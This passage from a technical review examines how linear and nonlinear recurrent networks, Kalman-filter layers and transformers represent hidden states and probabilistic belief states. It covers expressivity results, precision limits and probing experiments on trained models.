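
Renormalising less often would take less computation. A layer could run a linear recurrence over a stretch of text and rescale its state only between stretches. In the example with five thoroughly shuffled variables, a 32-bit state could go about 50 prints without rescaling before it lost accuracy. Siems and colleagues suggest combining linear recurrence with periodic normalisation, but leave it to future work.

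### Kalman filters as network layers

The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, tracks a quantity that drifts at random and can only be measured with noise. Its belief is a bell curve with a mean and a certainty λ, the inverse of the variance. Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, turned it into a layer for language models. In each channel, the certainty follows

```
λₜ = λₜ₋₁ / (a² + p λₜ₋₁) + φₜ
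```

where a is a decay factor, p is the variance of the random drift and φₜ is the certainty that the current token adds. This update is nonlinear, but it can also postpone its division. If λ is a fraction u/v, then u and v follow a linear rule:

```
u  →  (1 + pφ) u + a²φ v
v  →         p u + a² v
```

A scan can combine these steps by multiplying 2 × 2 matrices. For a = p = φ = 1 and a start at 1/1, the fractions are 3/2, 8/5 and 21/13, approaching about 1.618. The numerator and denominator keep growing, and without rescaling they would overflow the 32-bit format after about 92 steps. Rescaling them inside the scan doesn't change the result, because only their ratio matters. Once all the certainties are known, the mean multiplied by the certainty follows an ordinary linear recurrence, which a second scan computes. At 2,048 tokens, the researchers' fastest program was about 350 times faster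 than a step-by-step filter.

Setting p to zero makes the update linear. In a test of this change, accuracy fell by 14.9 percentage points on a task of copying selected tokens and by 12.1 on one of compressing a sequence, but hardly changed on memorisation and exact recall. Setting p to zero also removes random drift, so the certainty grows without limit, and the comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the nonlinearity.

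In language models with 180 million parameters, the new layer averaged 42.8% on eight tests of common sense, compared with 42.3% for Mamba and 42.2% for a transformer. A transformer with only its last layer replaced by the new one averaged 45.0%. Each result comes from a single training run.

The layer does not solve the problem of discrete beliefs. A bell curve has a single peak, so it cannot represent the belief that a value is either 2 or −2. The layer also keeps a separate curve for each channel and does not store how the channels depend on one another.

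Shaj and colleagues also report that one or two layers solve the word problem for A₅, and conclude that the nonlinear update takes the layer beyond TC⁰. The experiment is weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests, because they counted a task as solved if at least one of five runs reached 90% accuracy. They also took the results for the other architectures from the 2024 experiments on groups with 60 elements.

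At fixed precision, the layer cannot track A₅ on inputs of every length if rounding preserves the order of numbers. The new certainty always increases with the old one, so when the same input repeats, the certainty moves in one direction until it settles. The second recurrence then has a fixed positive multiplier, so a stack of these layers cannot even compute parity, for the same reason that a diagonal network with nonnegative multipliers cannot.

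## Nonlinear networks and transformers on probabilistic automata

Siems and colleagues suggest that nonlinear RNNs may track probabilities better than linear ones because a nonlinear update can renormalise the belief at every step. The main theorems about nonlinear RNNs and hidden states don't use this ability. The networks in these theorems store unnormalised probabilities and divide only at the output, as a linear RNN would. The transformers in comparable theorems do the same.

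### Random outputs and hidden states

In most of these theorems, the automaton generates strings. In each state it picks a symbol at random and moves to the next state, until it eventually stops. A language model has to give every string the same probability as the automaton does.

Such an automaton is deterministic if it has one start state and if the current state and the symbol it writes always determine the next state. The string then determines the state, even though the symbols are random. For example, a model that predicts each word from the previous two is a deterministic automaton whose states are pairs of words. Tracking the state of a deterministic automaton is ordinary state tracking, except that each state also has a list of next-symbol probabilities.

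Other automata hide their state. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, give a small example. The automaton writes a and moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 1 it writes b with probability 0.9 and c with probability 0.1, and in state 2 the other way round. It stays in its state after a b and stops after a c. To predict the next symbol, a network needs a belief about the state:

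| b's so far | Odds of state 1 against state 2 | Probability that the next symbol is b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.899 |

The last column changes with every b, so no deterministic automaton with finitely many states can reproduce it exactly. However, tracking whether there have been no b's, one, or more than one is enough to keep the error below 0.01.

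Approximation is harder if later evidence can cancel earlier evidence. Suppose a coin lands on heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and both are equally likely at first. The belief about which coin it is depends on how many more heads than tails there have been, which has no upper limit. A finite automaton has limited states, so it must reach the same state after two runs of heads of different lengths. If each run is then followed by as many tails as the shorter run had heads, the correct probability of heads is 0.5 in one case and at least 0.52 in the other, but the automaton gives the same answer for both. Every finite automaton is therefore wrong by at least 0.01 on some sequence. Such sequences are rare because either coin soon produces a clear majority, so a small automaton can still be right on most strings.

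### Where a nonlinear RNN divides

Svete and Cotterell proved that simple RNN language models whose units output only 0 or 1 can represent all deterministic probabilistic automata and no others. Such a network is itself a deterministic automaton, because D units have at most 2ᴰ states and the current state and input symbol determine the next state. To build a network from an automaton, they use one unit for each pair of a state and the symbol that led to it. One matrix marks the pairs that can follow the current state, another marks the pairs that contain the symbol just read, and a threshold keeps the only pair with both marks. The output matrix then gives the next-symbol probabilities.

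Matching probabilities can take an RNN many more units than recognising strings. For a fixed alphabet, an RNN can follow any automaton with N states using a number of units proportional to √N. But some automata require a number proportional to N if the RNN must also match the probabilities, because each state can have its own unrelated next-symbol distribution.

The upper limit applies to every fixed-precision RNN, because each is a finite automaton. So neither a linear RNN nor an LSTM can represent the automaton in the table exactly.

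With more bits, hidden states come within reach. Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, proved that a ReLU network can represent every probabilistic automaton, including those that have no deterministic equivalent. It again has one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. Let u be the probability that the automaton writes the string so far, then the symbol y′, and ends in state q′. The unit for (q′, y′) computes

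```
max(u + 1 − 1, 0) = u    if y′ is the symbol just read
max(u + 0 − 1, 0) = 0    otherwise
```

The ReLU only discards the units for symbols that did not occur. The remaining values follow the linear update with one matrix per symbol.

After "abb", the units for states 1 and 2 hold 0.405 and 0.005. Their sum, 0.41, is the probability that the automaton's string begins with "abb". The output function divides both values by this sum, giving a belief of 0.988 in state 1 and 0.012 in state 2. The probability that the next symbol is b is then 0.890, as in the table. The result of the division never goes back into the recurrence, so the stored values shrink as the string gets longer, and the number of bits needed to store them grows in proportion to its length.

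Language models usually end in a softmax, which can do the division. If the output function supplies the logarithm of each unnormalised next-symbol probability, the softmax exponentiates these logarithms and divides each result by the sum of the results. The logarithm of an impossible symbol's probability is minus infinity, so the exact version needs infinite outputs. Svete and colleagues avoid them by giving every string a tiny positive probability, and then replace the logarithm with an ordinary feedforward network. The resulting language model can come arbitrarily close to the original distribution.

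This guarantee concerns total variation distance, which adds up the errors in the probabilities of all strings. Very long strings have little total probability, so the network may be badly wrong on them and still meet the guarantee. For any one probabilistic automaton and any positive error, even a deterministic automaton can meet it, by storing every prefix up to a length that the string will almost certainly not exceed. The theorem's practical advantage is that the network needs only as many units as the number of states times the number of symbols.

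The construction does not show that nonlinear recurrence can do more than linear recurrence, because a linear layer with unrestricted transition matrices can store the same probabilities with one entry per state and use the same output function. A nonlinear RNN that divided at every step could avoid the loss of scale, but Svete and colleagues do not build one. They also leave open whether training would produce their construction.

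A fixed-precision RNN can represent hidden-state automata too if it is allowed to write intermediate symbols, as Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Several intermediate texts can then lead to the same final string, whose probability is the sum of theirs.

### Transformers that multiply matrices in rounds

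A transformer can compute the same matrix products with a parallel scan. Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues proved in *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) that on the order of log T layers are enough to run any weighted automaton on strings of length T. With softmax attention and ordinary feedforward layers, the result is approximate, but the network's size does not depend on the permitted error. For an automaton with n states, the embedding needs on the order of n² numbers, enough to hold a matrix, and the feedforward layers have a width of order n⁴. The result covers hidden Markov models, which are a special case of weighted automata, but the transformer outputs an unnormalised vector that must then be normalised to give a belief.

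In *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) included that step and counted the bits of precision needed. If the transitions are deterministic, log₂ T layers and logarithmic precision suffice for a sequence of T symbols. For five states and a sequence of 1,000 symbols, their formulas give 10 layers, an embedding of 56 numbers and feedforward layers of width 550.

Random transitions require more resources because the products can shrink exponentially. The construction therefore uses a number of bits proportional to T, and a separate feedforward network with on the order of log T layers normalises the result at the end. The proof also requires every transition and every observation to have a probability above some fixed positive number. This excludes printed values, because they rule out some states completely.

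In general, transformers probably need a number of layers that grows with log T. Deterministic automata are a special case of hidden Markov models, so the limit for S₅ applies here too. Unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, log-precision transformers of fixed depth and polynomial width cannot approximate the belief states of every hidden Markov model with an error that shrinks as a power of the sequence length.

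### Beliefs inside trained networks

Researchers have also looked for beliefs in networks that learned only to predict the next symbol. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on a process called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes to each of the others with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

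If all three states are equally likely at first, the belief after reading A is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After reading A and then B, it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and the points for all possible strings form a fractal.

The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer at every position and used linear regression to predict the correct belief from them. The predictions reproduced the fractal, including for inputs left out of the regression. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best linear map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

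Mess3 is a weak test of whether the network stores more than its next prediction, because a linear map can turn the next-symbol probabilities into the belief. A better test uses a process that writes two random bits, then 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about its five states, and many of them lead to the same next prediction. The probe recovered these beliefs too, but only when it read all layers together. The distances between the recovered points matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

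These results do not show that a transformer can track a belief indefinitely. The context was only 10 symbols long, so there are only 88,572 possible Mess3 inputs, and four layers can combine information from all ten positions. The influence of earlier symbols on the belief also fades in Mess3. By Birkhoff's theorem, the difference between two observers' beliefs, measured on a logarithmic scale, shrinks by at least a tenth at each step. A network that uses only a fixed number of recent symbols can therefore approximate the belief for sequences of any length.

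Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network updates one belief into the next. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) instead interprets attention as moving information within the triangle of beliefs to build the final geometry.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), both transformers and recurrent networks (LSTMs, GRUs and simple RNNs) learned the expected belief geometry on Mess3 and three other processes.

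Large language models form similar representations of processes that appear only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models strings of 20,000 symbols generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The finding extends to networks that rely heavily on linear recurrence, since two of the models, from the Qwen3.5 family, consist mostly of Gated DeltaNet layers.

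The researchers then changed the part of the activations that the probe had identified. The models predicted about as well as before when the researchers inserted the appropriate belief, but much worse when they inserted an unrelated one. This shows that the models use the belief information, which probing alone cannot show.

The long prompts still do not show that the models have long memory. Their predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 symbols to settle, presumably because the models first had to infer the process. After that, Qwen3.5-9B predicted the paper's four main example processes about as well as a method that knows the process but looks at only the last 4 to 11 symbols. The smallest model was sometimes no better than a method that looks at a single symbol. Intermediate layers often contained enough information to make better predictions than the model's output, so output accuracy may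 understate what the models track.

### Recurrent networks against transformers

Hu and colleagues compared a single-layer ReLU RNN with transformers of one to seven layers. They trained on 5 million sequences of 120 symbols for each task, with the hidden process fixed. The RNN reached an error below 0.05 at the full length on every task. The transformers' results depended on the kind of process:

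| Task | Must the belief update divide? | Transformers with up to seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random hidden Markov model | yes | a few layers were enough at any tested length |
| Circular moves that sometimes slip backwards | no | the length they could handle roughly doubled with each layer |
| Circular moves with rare full reveals | no | failed even on short sequences |

The task with slips is a noisy version of permutation tracking. Each input moves a hidden state along one of several circles through all the states, but with a small probability the state moves backwards instead. The inputs carry no evidence about the state, so the belief only spreads out and its entries always sum to one. A linear layer with one entry per state could therefore compute it exactly. In the hardest task, the process occasionally reveals its exact state, which a linear layer can treat as a reset. The RNN's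 success on these two tasks therefore doesn't show whether nonlinear division helps. The random model does require division, but old observations soon stop affecting the belief.

Training explains much of the transformers' difficulty. When Hu and colleagues supplied the correct belief at every step, transformers learned belief tracking on all the processes, though often only up to a sequence length that depended on their depth. The transformers failed completely only when they had to learn from rare reveals. Similarly, Qwen3-0.6B did worse on Python sessions with fewer printed values. Random starts also affected the transformers more than the RNN. On a related task, multiplying matrices that preserve vector length, a seven-layer transformer could not handle even 26 symbols, although the researchers tried several training schedules. They suspect that it converged too slowly.

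### Linear against nonlinear memory

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares a transformer, an LSTM and the linear RNN Mamba, and reports a different ranking. The networks were trained on hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence came from a new random model, and a ten-token header described the model's probabilities. Training sequences had 20 observations, and test sequences had up to 50. Mamba came closest to the exact probabilities, the transformer also came very close, and the LSTM failed.

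LSTMs learned the belief geometry of Mess3, and a simple ReLU RNN learned every process in the study by Hu and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but cannot maintain a belief about something that changes randomly therefore does not hold in general. The networks in the other experiments trained on a single process, whereas the LSTM that Agarwal and colleagues tested had to read a new set of probabilities from the header and apply it at every step. That LSTM had nine layers and more parameters than Mamba, so its size is unlikely to explain its failure. Poor training or the difficulty of using the header is a more likely explanation.

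Mamba's success does not show that its linear update can maintain a belief for long. With random transition probabilities, the influence of past states usually fades quickly, and Mamba's nine layers can combine many recent observations nonlinearly.

In another task from the same study, the hidden state is a random permutation of 20 items that never changes but is revealed gradually. The networks saw up to 18 input-output pairs and had to predict the output for a new input. The correct belief gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ permutations, but a linear layer needs only 20 entries, one to mark each output as used, and its decoder can divide by the number of unused outputs. Tracking a hidden state with very many possible values therefore need not be difficult if the belief has a simple form.

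None of these tasks combines partial reveals with changes whose effects last, as when a program shuffles its variables unpredictably and occasionally prints one. Postponing the division is most likely to hurt a linear layer when a task combines the two.

Reinforcement learning agents often see only part of their surroundings and need a memory. Zhao and colleagues point to strong results for linear RNNs on such tasks and note that nonlinear RNNs often suffer from optimisation problems. So a nonlinear RNN may score lower because it is hard to train rather than because of limits on what it can represent.

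Storing uncertainty explicitly may matter more than whether the rest of the memory is linear. In *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Luis (2024) trained agents with a Kalman filter as a memory layer. This layer outperformed other kinds of memory on tasks where good decisions depend on knowing how uncertain the state is. Like the Kalman layer of Shaj and colleagues, it runs as a parallel scan but cannot represent a choice between separate possibilities, such as two orders of the same variables.
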